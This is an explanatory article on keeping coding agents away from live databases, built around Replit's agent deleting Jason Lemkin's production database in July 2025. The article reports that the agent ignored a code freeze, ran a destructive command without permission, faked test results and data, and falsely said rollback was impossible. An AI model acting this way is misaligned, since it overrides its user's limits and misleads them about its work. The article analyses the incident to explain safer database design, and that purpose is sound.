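# Separating development and production environments for coding agents after the 2025 Replit database deletion

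## Background: live data, test data and coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes software by running commands, editing files and querying databases in a loop. Most of the apps it works on keep their records in a database. A careful team keeps at least a production database, which holds users' live data, and a development database, which can be lost without harming users. Developers call this environment separation, and the practice is much older than coding agents. It became urgent for teams using coding agents in July 2025, when Replit's agent deleted an app's live database after the user, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. Replit, which lets people build and host apps in a web browser, now gives every app both a development and a production database.

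### Tables, rows and two ways to lose them

A database stores information in tables. Every table has named columns, and every row holds one record. A small shop might keep its customers like this:

| id | name | city |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana Ruiz | Lisbon |
| 2 | Ben Okafor | Leeds |
| 3 | Chloe Martin | Lyon |

The schema is the structure: the fact that there is a customers table, that it has these three columns, that id holds a whole number and that no two rows share one. The three people are the data. Programs read and change both by sending short statements in a language called SQL. This one removes data:

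```sql
DELETE FROM customers;
```

A DELETE statement usually has a WHERE clause that selects which rows to remove. Adding `WHERE id = 2` here would remove only Ben Okafor. Without the clause, the statement removes every row and leaves "a valid, but empty table", according to *DELETE*, the statement's manual page for PostgreSQL, the database system that Replit uses. The server returns the number of rows it removed, here `DELETE 3`. It raises no error, because the statement is valid SQL even if its writer left out the WHERE clause by mistake.

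The next statement goes further:

```sql
DROP TABLE customers;
```

DROP TABLE removes the table itself, along with its indexes and rules. After the DELETE, an app's search for a customer returns no results, but after the DROP TABLE the query fails because the table no longer exists. PostgreSQL runs both commands without a confirmation prompt. Once the change is committed, no SQL statement can undo it, and the shop has to restore the data from an earlier copy, if one exists.

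An account needs the DELETE privilege on a table to remove its rows, and PostgreSQL lets only the table's owner and a few more powerful accounts run *DROP TABLE*. These restrictions protect small apps less, because they often do everything through a single account, and the account that creates a table owns it.

### What the database server checks

A program reaches a database through a connection string, a line of text with the server's address and the means of getting in. In the format that PostgreSQL's *Database Connection Control Functions* sets out, the shop's might look like this:

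```
postgresql://shop_app:secret@live-db:5432/shop
```

Here `shop_app` is the account, `secret` is its password, `live-db` is the machine, 5432 is the port on which the database server listens, and `shop` is the database. The string is a credential, something a service accepts as permission to act. According to a PostgreSQL handbook from Packt, a caller can connect only if a server is running at that address and port, the database and the user exist on it, it accepts connections from the caller's machine, and the password (or whatever other proof the server requires) is correct. The server then checks each statement against the account's permissions and runs it if they allow it.

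The server checks nothing else. It has no information about whether a person, a program or a language model wrote the statement, or about what anyone told the caller beforehand. Even if the shop's owner said that morning that nobody was to touch the customer records, a DELETE sent over a connection with the right password would still run. To stop it at the server, someone has to change something the server does check, for example by withdrawing the account's DELETE privilege or keeping the connection string from the caller.

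Good practice has long been to keep that string out of the app's code as well. The Twelve-Factor App's *Config* (2011), part of a set of guidelines for web applications, defines an app's configuration as everything that can vary between its deploys, or running copies, including database addresses and passwords. An app passes the guidelines' test if the team could publish its code as it stands without exposing a credential. Developers who follow the advice put the connection string in an environment variable, a named value set outside the code that the program reads when it starts. On Replit the variable is `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the editor and to the production database in the published app.

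The drawback of this convenience is that `DELETE FROM customers;` looks the same whether it will delete test records or all of the shop's real customer records. Which records it deletes depends on a value stored elsewhere, so someone reading only the statement cannot tell.

### Why teams kept environments apart

The Twelve-Factor App's *Dev/prod parity* defines development as a developer making live edits to a local copy of the app, and production as the running copy that users access. Many teams add a staging environment between the two, where they test changes on a system similar to production.

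Someone building a feature fills tables with invented customers, empties them and runs half-finished code, perhaps dozens of times a day. Any of these routine steps could cause an emergency on a live database, so developers use a separate one. Separation also means that fewer people need the production password, which is an application of least privilege, the principle of giving an identity only the permissions its work needs. Using live data in tests can also trigger actions in outside systems. GitLab, which hosts other people's code, used to load a fresh copy of its production database into staging every 24 hours. It removed the webhooks, which are automatic messages to other companies' systems, so that no test could send one by accident.

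The Twelve-Factor guidelines recommend making development and production environments as similar as possible, even though they are separate, because a fault that cannot appear in development will first appear in production. Traditionally, weeks passed between releases, and different people wrote the code and deployed it. The guidelines recommend reducing the gap to hours and having the same people do both. Human gatekeepers between developers and the live system were therefore already disappearing before language models could run commands, although the separate databases and passwords remained.

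Separate environments give little protection when the work itself is on the live system, as GitLab found on January 31, 2017. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), a surge of load, partly from spam, had stopped the live database server from updating its standby copy, and an engineer had to empty the standby's data directory to restart the process. In a first account the next day, GitLab (2017) noted that he had already said he was going to sign off, and that frustration was setting in. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) counted tiredness among the causes. At around 23:30 UTC he ran the removal on the primary server, believing that he was on the standby. He stopped it within a second or two, but about 300 GB had gone and only some 4.5 GB was left. The team then discovered that it had no daily backups. The backup program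 was too old for the database and had failed every time, and the mail server had rejected the warning emails. GitLab restored the site from staging, where the same engineer had happened to copy the live database for a test about six hours before the deletion. Copying the data back over slow disks took around 18 hours, roughly as long as GitLab.com was down, and the company permanently lost an estimated 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

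### How a coding agent works

A language model on its own produces only text. A program called a harness turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools, such as one for running commands. The model outputs either a message for the user or a command to run. If it outputs a command, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a message.

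Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, gives the example of a user asking the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. Nobody specified these steps, and each depends on the result of the one before.

Claude Code runs commands with the user's own access, so it can do anything the user could do from the command line. If the terminal holds the production connection string, one of those commands can be a DELETE on live customer records, and the server will run it like any other.

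An instruction to leave the database alone enters this loop as text. It makes some requests from the model less likely, but it doesn't change which commands the server will accept. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in the conversation can be lost this way, and advises users to put lasting rules in a file that the harness loads at the start of every session. Some harnesses also check the model's requests before executing them. In Claude Code, for example, users can choose to approve commands themselves or have a classifier block risky ones. These checks are part of the harness, so if a command gets past them, only the password and the permissions can stop it.

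### Vibe coding

Both professional programmers and people who had never written a program took up these tools. In February 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He described accepting every change without reading it and pasting error messages back to the model without comment. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, reserves the term for building software without looking at the code. It uses "agentic programming" for letting a model write all the code but still reviewing it. The entry recommends vibe coding mainly for disposable software that only its creator or a small group will use.

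Writers use the term "vibe coding" more loosely than that. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) surveyed the literature and found that, of the 144 sources dealing with audience or task, 78% described vibe coding as something for novices or non-programmers and 53% as a way for experts to work faster; many described it as both. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes one such novice, a professor of primary school studies who wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, then tested it and had the bugs corrected. The tool made significant mistakes, but she got her app without expert help.

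*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) concluded that non-professionals would probably struggle to build anything complex, drawing on earlier research in which one user pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the model. Later evidence is more favourable. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached their goal, with hard evidence such as passing tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. On the looser standard of at least partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%.

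Those numbers measure whether people got what they asked for in the session. The researchers could not observe what happened to the software afterwards, and an app can pass its tests while using the same database for experiments and paying customers. If anything, the narrow gap makes this more common, since more people can now build an app that holds live data without ever having worked alongside someone who runs a live system.

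### What changes when an agent runs the commands

GitLab's engineer typed one wrong command and noticed almost at once, but an agent's user may never see the commands it runs. In Anthropic's data, each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before handing control back. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, which include which commands to run. Experts' prompts typically set off more actions than novices' did, twelve compared with five. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, is the work closest to production, and its share of sessions rose from 14% to 21% in seven months. The percentages are approximate because a model classified the sessions, and they exclude agents that run with no person in the conversation.

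This weakens a remedy that suited GitLab. After its outage, the company chose to make it more obvious which machine an engineer was working on and to make recovery easier. It decided against blocking dangerous commands because a block on one command leaves many other ways to lose data. A clearer label helps an engineer who checks the screen before running a command, but not a user who has asked an agent to repair the login page and stepped away while it runs a series of commands.

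The separation also depends on what the user knows. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one participant remarked that handling development and production is "second nature" to software people and hard for everyone else without training. Lemkin's company SaaStr, which runs a community for software businesses, wrote in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*: "We never thought preview and dev databases would be … the same single database." A professional team that uses one database at least knows the risk, but someone who has never heard of a development database will not ask the agent to create one. For these users, the separation exists only if the platform sets it up unasked.

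## The July 2025 deletion

Jason Lemkin, who invests in software startups and says he is not a programmer, began building an app with Replit's agent on July 10, 2025. He gave himself 30 days to get it ready for release and posted about his progress on X. Rebholz's *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (2025) recounts it day by day. The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog.

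### Growing trust and early warnings

Lemkin had a prototype within hours. In a post of July 12, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he called clicking "Deploy" a "pure dopamine hit". Three and a half days into the project he had spent $607.70 beyond his $25 monthly plan, and he then spent more than $200 in a single day. He expected to pay $8,000 a month at that rate and wrote that he wasn't even mad. According to Rebholz, he was already spending about 80% of his time on testing. He clicked through the app, found faults and described them to the agent, because he could not fix the code himself.

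The trouble began on July 13, when the agent added invented people to the database while trying to fix faults and overwrote the app's database without asking. Gil, in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also describes fake reports and a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. On July 15 Lemkin started isolating each day's changes to protect his existing work. The next day he learned that the agent had produced test results from hard-coded values instead of the app's actual data, which the test required.

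Lemkin called all this lying. On July 17, his eighth day, he posted that the agent had spent the whole day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. By then he had known for four days that the agent could overwrite the app's records unasked, because it had already done so.

### The freeze and the empty database

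Lemkin's remedy was a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the code or the live system. He had no setting to turn one on, so he wrote the rules in the project's `replit.md`, a file of standing directions for the agent. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, which cites his screenshots, the file prohibited further changes without explicit permission and required the agent to show every proposed change first. SaaStr later counted eleven warnings in capital letters and tied them to the freeze. But in The Register's report, Lemkin mentions the eleven warnings right after complaining that the agent had created 4,000 records of fictional people, so he may have been talking about the invented data.

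In a July 18 post headed "Day 9", reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*, Lemkin wrote that he had got up early the day before, eager to continue even though the agent was "constantly ignoring code freezes". He wrote that by the end of that day he and the agent had rewritten the core pages and made them much better, but that the agent then deleted the production database.

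That wording puts the deletion late on July 17. According to Rebholz, Lemkin worked past midnight and found the database empty in the early hours of July 18. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry also gives July 18. Gil places the deletion on day 8, and Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* places it on day 9. A loss around midnight would explain most of the disagreement.

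It is less clear whether Lemkin was present during the deletion. Fast Company reports that he returned to the project and found the records gone. This fits one of his posts, in which he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted the database between his last session and the current one. It also fits an early message from the agent, quoted in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, which stated that the system had worked when he last logged in, that the database now appeared empty, and that something must have cleared it in between. But in a later message, the agent described Lemkin crying "No" and "Stop" as the command ran, too late to prevent the deletion.

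When questioned, the agent said it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. It said it had destroyed all production data. The list that Tom's Hardware quotes includes records of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies, and SaaStr gives the same figures. Lemkin asked the agent to rate the severity on a 100-point scale, and it answered 95.

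### The rollback and Replit's reply

When Lemkin also asked about recovery, the agent said that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all earlier versions anyway. Both statements were false. On July 19 Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked. Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about software failures, credits him with going against the agent's advice. Most reports say Lemkin recovered the data himself, but Fast Company credits Replit.

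Some of the coverage was never corrected. Four days after Lemkin's post, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) still reported that Replit had no rollback and that everything was lost. NDTV described the loss as an entire "code base", and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* used both "codebase" and "database", although Lemkin and Replit spoke of a database. heise online reports around 100 hours of lost work, whereas SaaStr gives 100 hours as the time spent building before the deletion. The rollback should have preserved most of that work.

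Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X on July 20. He wrote that the agent, working in development, had deleted data from the production database, which he called "unacceptable" and said "should never be possible". He said his team had worked over the weekend and begun giving apps separate development and production databases to prevent such a deletion "categorically". He also said Replit had backups and a one-click restore, and he promised a planning-only mode in response to complaints about code freezes. According to TechTarget, he added that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation and that Replit was fixing this. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised a postmortem.

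Lemkin answered, "Mega improvements - love it!" But that Sunday he had also posted that nobody could enforce a code freeze in an app like Replit, and he wrote that the agent violated the freeze again seconds later. He then found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of code, without deleting a database. The Register reported his conclusion that the service was not ready for non-technical people building commercial software, though he was still using it two days later.

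### What the evidence supports

Lemkin had reason to blame Replit, but Masad, who had reason to deny it, confirmed that his product had destroyed a customer's live data. Replit also confirmed the underlying design when it launched separate databases for development and production. It said in its announcement, excerpted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that Replit apps had until then "used a single database for both development and live customer data".

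Lemkin's posts and screenshots are good evidence of what the agent's messages contained and when he saw them, but they are only a selection. The Stack noted that he did not post his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. It also described "production" as a rather grand word for a quickly made pet project. Lemkin himself called it a demo app, but one with real data.

The agent's confession is much weaker evidence, even though news reports quoted it more than anything else. A language model has no record of its motives. When asked why something happened, it generates an answer that fits the conversation so far, and this conversation was angry. Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, infers from the posts that Lemkin routinely pressed the agent about its mistakes until it agreed that it had made things up, and at one point he had it write an apology to Replit's support team.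 In that setting, the agent was likely to produce "I panicked" regardless of what had emptied the tables.

The confession also fails on its own terms. Here is the order of events in the fullest version, which 80 Level quotes:

1. The database appeared empty.
2. Drizzle reported "No changes detected", which made the next step seem safe.
3. The agent ran `npm run db:push`.

Drizzle is a library that connects JavaScript code to a database. Its push command compares the schema in the code with the schema in the database and alters the database to match. That can destroy data, for instance by dropping a table that is no longer defined in the code. But "No changes detected" means that the two schemas already match, and a push that finds nothing to alter should not delete any rows. If the agent ran the push because the database looked empty, the push also cannot explain why it looked empty. An earlier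 command may have cleared the tables, or the agent's confession may have the steps in the wrong order. The database server's statement log could show which happened, if Replit's server kept one. On July 20 Masad still described finding out "exactly what happened" as a task for the postmortem.

Other parts of the agent's account were wrong. It said it had destroyed "months of work" on a project about a week old, a claim 80 Level repeated in its headline. It also said it had destroyed every version of the database, which the rollback disproved. The counts of executives and companies are more credible because SaaStr repeated them after recovering its data. But the agent had been adding invented people to the database since July 13, so the totals alone do not show how many of the 1,206 executives were real.

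Masad confirmed that an agent working in development emptied tables of live data. The analysis of what went wrong does not depend on which command it used.

### Four conditions behind the loss

The app used one database for both development and production. If it had had two, and the agent's connection string had led only to the development one, the same command would have emptied test tables and left the live records alone. Lemkin would have lost some test data and perhaps an hour. SaaStr reaches the same conclusion and calls mixing the two its biggest problem. This assumes that the contact records would have been in the production database. Lemkin was still building the app, and if he had loaded his real contacts into the development database to try things out, a second database would have protected only the copy in production.

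**The agent's credential allowed deletion.** An account without the right to remove rows or drop tables could not have caused this loss, but Replit could not easily have withdrawn that right while development and production shared a database. Lemkin had asked the agent to build the app, so it had to create tables, and its account owned the tables it created and could therefore drop them. Even without the right to delete, the agent could still have overwritten rows with false ones, as it had on July 13.

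**The freeze was only an instruction.** It failed to prevent the deletion but did not cause it, since the agent could have emptied the database even if Lemkin had never declared a freeze. If Replit had enforced the freeze by blocking the agent from changing the database, the data would have survived that night. But an enforced freeze would not have protected the data on an ordinary working day, when Lemkin wanted the agent to make changes and the same command could have run. Repeating the instruction did not help. On July 18, Lemkin wrote that he could not get the agent to respect a freeze "for more than a chat or two", even with a long new prompt that another AI model had written for him.

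**The agent misreported the recovery options.** By the time Lemkin asked about a rollback, the rows were gone, so a truthful answer would have saved him distress and time but not prevented the deletion. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, an article published by Replit's database supplier Neon, explained that Neon typically kept a database's history for up to 7 days. If Lemkin had believed the false answer and begun re-entering his contacts by hand, the history he needed could have expired within the week. Masad's remark about the missing documentation offers an ordinary explanation for the false answer. Without information about the rollback feature, the model could only make a plausible guess, which it stated as fact.

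The loss required both the shared database and the permission to delete, so changing either would have prevented it. Replit changed the shared database, the only one of the two it could change without severely limiting the agent.

### Who was at fault

The case against Replit starts with its customers. The company advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with "0 coding skills" who had built software that saved his company $145,000. Replit gave such customers an agent that could run any command, connected it to the only copy of their live data, and let them publish with one click. Professional developers knew the danger of this setup well, even if Replit's users did not. Lemkin repeatedly told the agent in writing to stop, as a careful layman would, and the platform gave him no stronger means of stopping it. Masad conceded the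 main point when he wrote that the deletion should never have been possible.

The case against Lemkin starts with Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes the quick-start guide from the time, which said that rolling back to a checkpoint, a saved state of the project, discards all later changes, including "any database changes". (Users now have to select the database separately, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.) Replit had advertised "time travel" through a project's history in its changelog of May 16, 2025, and five days later Neon's article explained that this covered data as well as code. Lemkin had spent much of a week accusing the agent of making things up, yet he took its word that a rollback could not restore the database, which he could have checked in a few clicks. He had also watched the agent overwrite his database on July 13, but he continued to keep real records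 there and mentioned no copy of his own. Rebholz argues that the most basic software development practices would have prevented the episode, and Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organisations should never rely on AI guardrails alone.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different harms. Reading the guide would have shortened Lemkin's distress that night, but it would not have prevented the loss of any data. The guide was also less helpful to him than it looks. Its next sentence says that a rollback "affects your entire development environment", but Lemkin believed he had lost a production database and had never imagined that it was also the development database. Only someone who already knew this could be sure from that sentence that a rollback would restore his live data.

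Responsibility for the deletion therefore falls mainly on Replit, which designed the connection between the agent and the live data. Lemkin bears some responsibility for leaving real records where the agent could access them after the first overwriting, and more for believing the agent about the rollback. His own assessment was close to this. He told Fortune that if he had known at the start how unreliable the agent's statements were, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged what it told him about the database.

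## Separate databases and the argument that they make deletion impossible

Masad's promise to prevent such deletions "categorically" went further than a promise to improve the agent. A better agent would empty live tables less often, but on his account, separate databases would prevent an agent working in development from emptying them at all. Engineers call a system safe by construction against a harm if its design leaves no way to cause that harm, whatever the agent does. The term only makes sense in relation to a particular harm. For example, a design can make it impossible for an agent to delete customer records but still let it publish them.

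### Instructions, filters and missing credentials

An instruction such as Lemkin's code freeze only makes a forbidden command less likely, and the risk accumulates over many tasks. Suppose an agent told to leave live data alone ignores that instruction on one task in 10,000, independently each time. The chance that it obeys on all n tasks is 0.9999ⁿ. For 10,000 tasks that is about 37%, which leaves a 63% chance of at least one violation. One person building one app may never run that many tasks, but a platform with many customers will. Better models lower the violation rate, but as long as it stays above zero, somebody will eventually lose data.

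A filter is a program that inspects each command before it runs and can refuse it. It works even if the agent ignores every instruction, but it has to detect danger from the command itself. A filter that refuses only `DROP TABLE` lets `DELETE FROM customers;` through, and one that blocks both can miss a script that assembles the statement as it runs. The command that Lemkin's agent said it had used, `npm run db:push`, contains no SQL at all. The filter's author has to anticipate every way to lose data, which is why GitLab had decided against one.

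Withholding the credential takes no such foresight. If the agent has no password for the live database, the server rejects its connection before it can send any statement. This holds whether the agent misunderstood the task, "panicked" or followed a malicious instruction hidden in a web page.

### The argument in four premises

Put as an argument, the case for separate databases has four premises:

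1. A statement changes a database only if it arrives with a credential that may write there.
2. The agent's session holds no such credential for the production database.
3. Nothing the agent can set in motion uses such a credential on its behalf.
4. The database labelled "development" is not in fact the live one.

Therefore, no statement the agent issues can alter live data.

The argument is valid. Suppose a statement from the agent altered live data. By premise 1, it arrived with a credential that could write there. By premise 2, the agent's session did not supply a production credential, and by premise 3, no other program supplied one for it. That leaves the agent's ordinary development credential, which by premise 4 does not lead to live data. So anyone who doubts the conclusion for a particular app has to find a false premise. All four premises concern passwords, programs and addresses,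 so a person can check them without predicting what a language model will do.

Premise 1 depends mostly on the database server, which must require a credential from every caller and have no flaw that lets a caller skip the check. "Statement" also has to cover more than SQL, because a hosting company will delete an entire database at the request of anyone logged in to its website with the right permissions or holding a suitable API token. The argument therefore works only if such logins and tokens also count as credentials and the agent has none of them.

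In ordinary development, premise 2 is hard to maintain because passwords get copied into many places. The agent's session includes everything the agent can read: environment variables, the project's files, old scripts and whatever the user has pasted into the conversation. A single forgotten backup script containing the production password makes the premise false. The premise does allow a read-only production credential. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent that needs to look at live records should have only that kind of access.

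Premise 3 concerns the programs and people that legitimately hold the production password. The most important is the published app, which has to save its users' orders and messages. If the agent writes code for the app and that code later runs with the production password, the agent can change live data indirectly. The same can happen if a scheduled job runs the agent's code, or if a user copies the agent's script into a window connected to production. This premise is the hardest to satisfy because people use coding agents to write software that will run in production. The argument therefore covers only what an agent does while it is building. Once somebody publishes the result, protection depends on what that person or an automatic check examined first.

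Premise 4 is a special case of premise 2, because if the "development" database is really the live one, the development password is also a production password. It is listed separately because people miss it in a different way. An owner may confirm that the agent holds the development credential without checking which database that credential opens. To test the premise, the owner has to compare the addresses in the two connection strings, or create a recognisable record in the live app and see which database it appears in.

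### How Replit separates the databases

Replit builds the separation around the two values of `DATABASE_URL`. The shell and the agent's sessions get the development value, according to Replit, and only the published app gets the production one. The production value appears among the app's secrets in the publishing settings, and the built-in connection is absent from Secrets, the workspace's own store of passwords and keys. The permissions are as follows:

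| | Development database | Production database |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Reads and writes | Reads a copy |
| Published app | Does not use it | Reads and writes |
| Owner | Reads and writes | Reads, and writes after switching on editing |

The two databases also run on different companies' systems. Development databases run on Helium, Replit's own PostgreSQL service. According to Replit's guide *Database*, only the app itself can reach its development database, so a leaked connection string is useless to outsiders and to the owner's other apps. Production databases run on Neon, as Replit's *Production Databases* explains. Their connection strings contain a working password, and Replit tells owners to regenerate the credentials if a string leaks.

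For a new app with the default settings, this satisfies premises 1, 2 and 4. The owner can still undo it by copying the connection string from the production database's settings page and pasting it into a conversation with the agent, which puts a production credential in the agent's session. Replit warns owners not to paste the string into a chat, but that warning is only an instruction to the owner.

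Some apps never had this protection because they keep their live data outside Replit's production database. Replit gives the example of a connection to Supabase, another database host, stored in the workspace's Secrets. The agent can check an app's Secrets. If it finds the password to an outside database that holds real customer data, premise 2 is false, and Replit's ban on changing production applies to a database the app does not use.

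Owners also have ordinary reasons to reconnect the databases that Replit has separated. In *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a thread on Replit's forum, one user liked the separation but said that production filled up with real data while the development database stayed empty. Another participant advised asking the agent for a shell script that would connect to production and download everything. The script would need a production credential, and the only one an owner can easily find is the app's own, which also allows writes. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a user who found two databases "a little annoying" asked how to go back. One reply suggested pointing the published app at the development database, which would restore the layout that Lemkin had. SaaStr wrote that the new system restricts the agent to development "by default", which is more accurate than Masad's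 "categorically".

Under the default settings, though, the design's most important property is that it does not rely on the agent understanding it. The user who started *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture* had documented the two databases in `replit.md` in every way he could think of, and the agent still kept assuming that they were one. In the exchange he posted, it had been loading records for one city into development and had given him advice that made sense only if the records were also reaching production. Because of the mistake, those records had to be loaded again after publishing. If the databases had been shared, an agent this confused about which data was live could have done much more damage.

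The same user reported a different failure that separation does not prevent. He wrote that Replit had "lost" his production database by connecting to another production database, and that he needed eight hours to get the agent to find the right one. This is one user's account of an app with unusual connection settings, but it illustrates that an app can lose access to its data even when every row is intact.

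### One DROP TABLE in two layouts

Take the small shop with three customers, Ana Ruiz, Ben Okafor and Chloe Martin. The owner asks the agent to add a phone number to each customer record. The agent decides that it would be simpler to build the table again from scratch, and it runs this in the shell:

```
psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE customers;"
```

Here `psql` is PostgreSQL's command-line program. Before it starts, the shell replaces `$DATABASE_URL` with the connection string stored under that name.

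Under the old layout, this happens:

1. The string leads to the app's only database.
2. The server accepts the password and, because the account owns the table, drops it.
3. A visitor opens the shop. The published app uses the same string, asks for a customer and gets an error. The three customers' records are gone until someone restores them.

Under the new layout, the agent runs the identical command:

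1. The string leads to the development database on Helium.
2. The server accepts the password and drops the development copy of the table, which holds invented customers.
3. A visitor opens the shop. The published app uses its own value of `DATABASE_URL`, reaches the production database on Neon and finds Ana Ruiz where she was.

The agent made the same bad decision both times, and nothing filtered the command. If it then tried to drop the production table too, the server would return an error, because the only connection Replit gives the agent is to a read-only copy.

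Under the new layout, the deletion could still reach production, because Replit applies changes in the development schema to production when the owner next publishes. The development database now has no customers table, so unless the agent finishes rebuilding the table before then, the publishing step has to catch the difference.

### From forum requests to the default

According to Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of a Replit blog post, sharing one database between development and production simplified changes but risked problems with deployments. When the agent added a column during development, the published app had it immediately, without anyone having to transfer it.

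Replit's users discovered the drawback of a shared database well before Lemkin did, and were asking for separate ones in early 2025. In *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, a newcomer who had published an app wanted to be sure that his next update would not overwrite its data. When he ran the development version, a new sign-up appeared in the live records, and he realised that both versions used the same database. Another participant confirmed that Replit offered no direct way to have two databases and suggested workarounds.

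The first workaround was to keep live tables in a separate compartment of the same database. The live and test tables then have different names but share a password, so an account that can drop the test tables can usually drop the live ones too. A user who had tried it called it "not safe at all", because a single untested migration could destroy the database. The second workaround was to rent another database from Neon and connect the published app to it. This separates the data, provided that the agent can't get the new password. According to a user in *Multiple Databases?*, Replit's support staff recommended a third workaround, which was to create a second Replit project for production and copy the code across with Git, a program that tracks versions of code. This worked, but it required technical knowledge that Replit's customers were paying not to need.

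Replit had announced separate development and production databases before the deletion. Plushcap dates the company's blog post "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding" to May 15, 2025, and its summary of the post lists the separate databases among the features Replit was introducing. Customers apparently could not use them yet, since Replit's changelog for the next day covers that week's security release in detail and doesn't mention them. By early July, a Replit employee was recruiting testers. A participant in *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game* linked to her X post about the split, and the number in the post's address, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to July 2, eight days before Lemkin began his app.

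Replit had recognised the danger at least two months before the deletion, had designed a fix and was testing it. The publicity seems to have hurried the release. This makes Replit look more competent, but also more responsible for what happened, because it was still giving new customers a layout that it already planned to replace.

The public beta followed on July 21, the day after Masad's reply. It covered only new apps, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), and Replit promised to migrate existing apps automatically. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported plans to extend the separation to stored files, passwords and user logins, so the beta separated only the database at launch. Replit introduced a redesigned database pane in its August 1 release notes, meant to make development and production easier to tell apart.

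In *Development Database?*, a user reported that the heading "Development Database" had appeared overnight above a database full of real users' records, and that they could see no production database. Another user explained that only the interface had changed so far and that the migration would come later. Premise 4 was false until that migration happened. The new heading was arguably worse than none, because it could lead the owner to treat live records as disposable.

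In December 2025 Replit began moving development databases onto its own servers. New development databases have run on Helium since December 4, and the next day Replit made the new database the default for all new apps. Older development databases move one at a time, when the owner opens the app in the editor. According to Replit's *Database Upgrade*, the move copies the data, changes `DATABASE_URL` to the new address, and keeps the old connection string in the workspace's Secrets as `NEON_DATABASE_URL`. An owner can now tell a current development database from a production one by its address, because the development address contains `helium` and the production database is at Neon.

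The automatic migration was less complete than promised. If an app's development database is still on Neon, the owner has to create a production database from the publishing settings. The user who asked *How to get PRODUCTION database?* had built an app for his workplace in July 2025, found only a development database and signed up with Neon himself to get a second one. When he wanted to move the live data back to Replit, he still saw only the development database, and another user had to tell him which box to tick.

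### Forked apps that shared one database

The most serious exception involved copies of apps. Replit users can fork, or remix, an app to get their own copy, which they can change without touching the original's code. Under the old Neon arrangement, the copy included the original's `DATABASE_URL`, so both apps and their published versions used the same database.

Suppose someone forks the shop to try out a new design. The fork's editor shows a development database, and the agent has the credential for that database only. Nobody publishes anything, and no other program acts for the agent. The agent empties the customers table to start afresh, and the original shop loses its customer records. Premises 1, 2 and 3 all seem to hold, but the live data is gone because premise 4 was false.

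A fork was also an obvious choice for a careful developer. The developer of the live basketball game who started the forum thread on best practice had remixed his project to get a safe place for development. He gave up because he had to set up logins again and the database did not seem to carry over properly. Replit acknowledges that changes in a remix could affect the original app. Its guides do not report a case in which an agent destroyed data this way, so the evidence shows only that the same kind of loss could happen.

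Replit scheduled the shutdown of the shared databases, which kept this route open, for June 8, 2026, more than ten months after Masad's promise. Its guide for owners of affected apps applies to remixes made before January 9, 2026 from an app that already had a database. Before the shutdown, owners could test premise 4 using the guide's method, which is to compare the old database address from the source app with the one in the remix's publishing settings. If the addresses match, the apps share a database. Replit's database pane also shows the warning "external database detected" in some of these apps.

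To remove a way for agents to delete live data, Replit had to switch off shared databases that some live apps were still using, and moving those apps carried its own risks. The owner of an affected app had to export the data from the shared database, load it into the app's own development database and then publish with a new production database. The import command drops any matching tables before it recreates them, and copying development data to production overwrites existing production data. Owners whose users were still saving records needed a maintenance window, or the export would miss the newest records. Replit warned that owners who did nothing by the deadline risked downtime and permanent data loss.

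### Diagnosing live faults without write access

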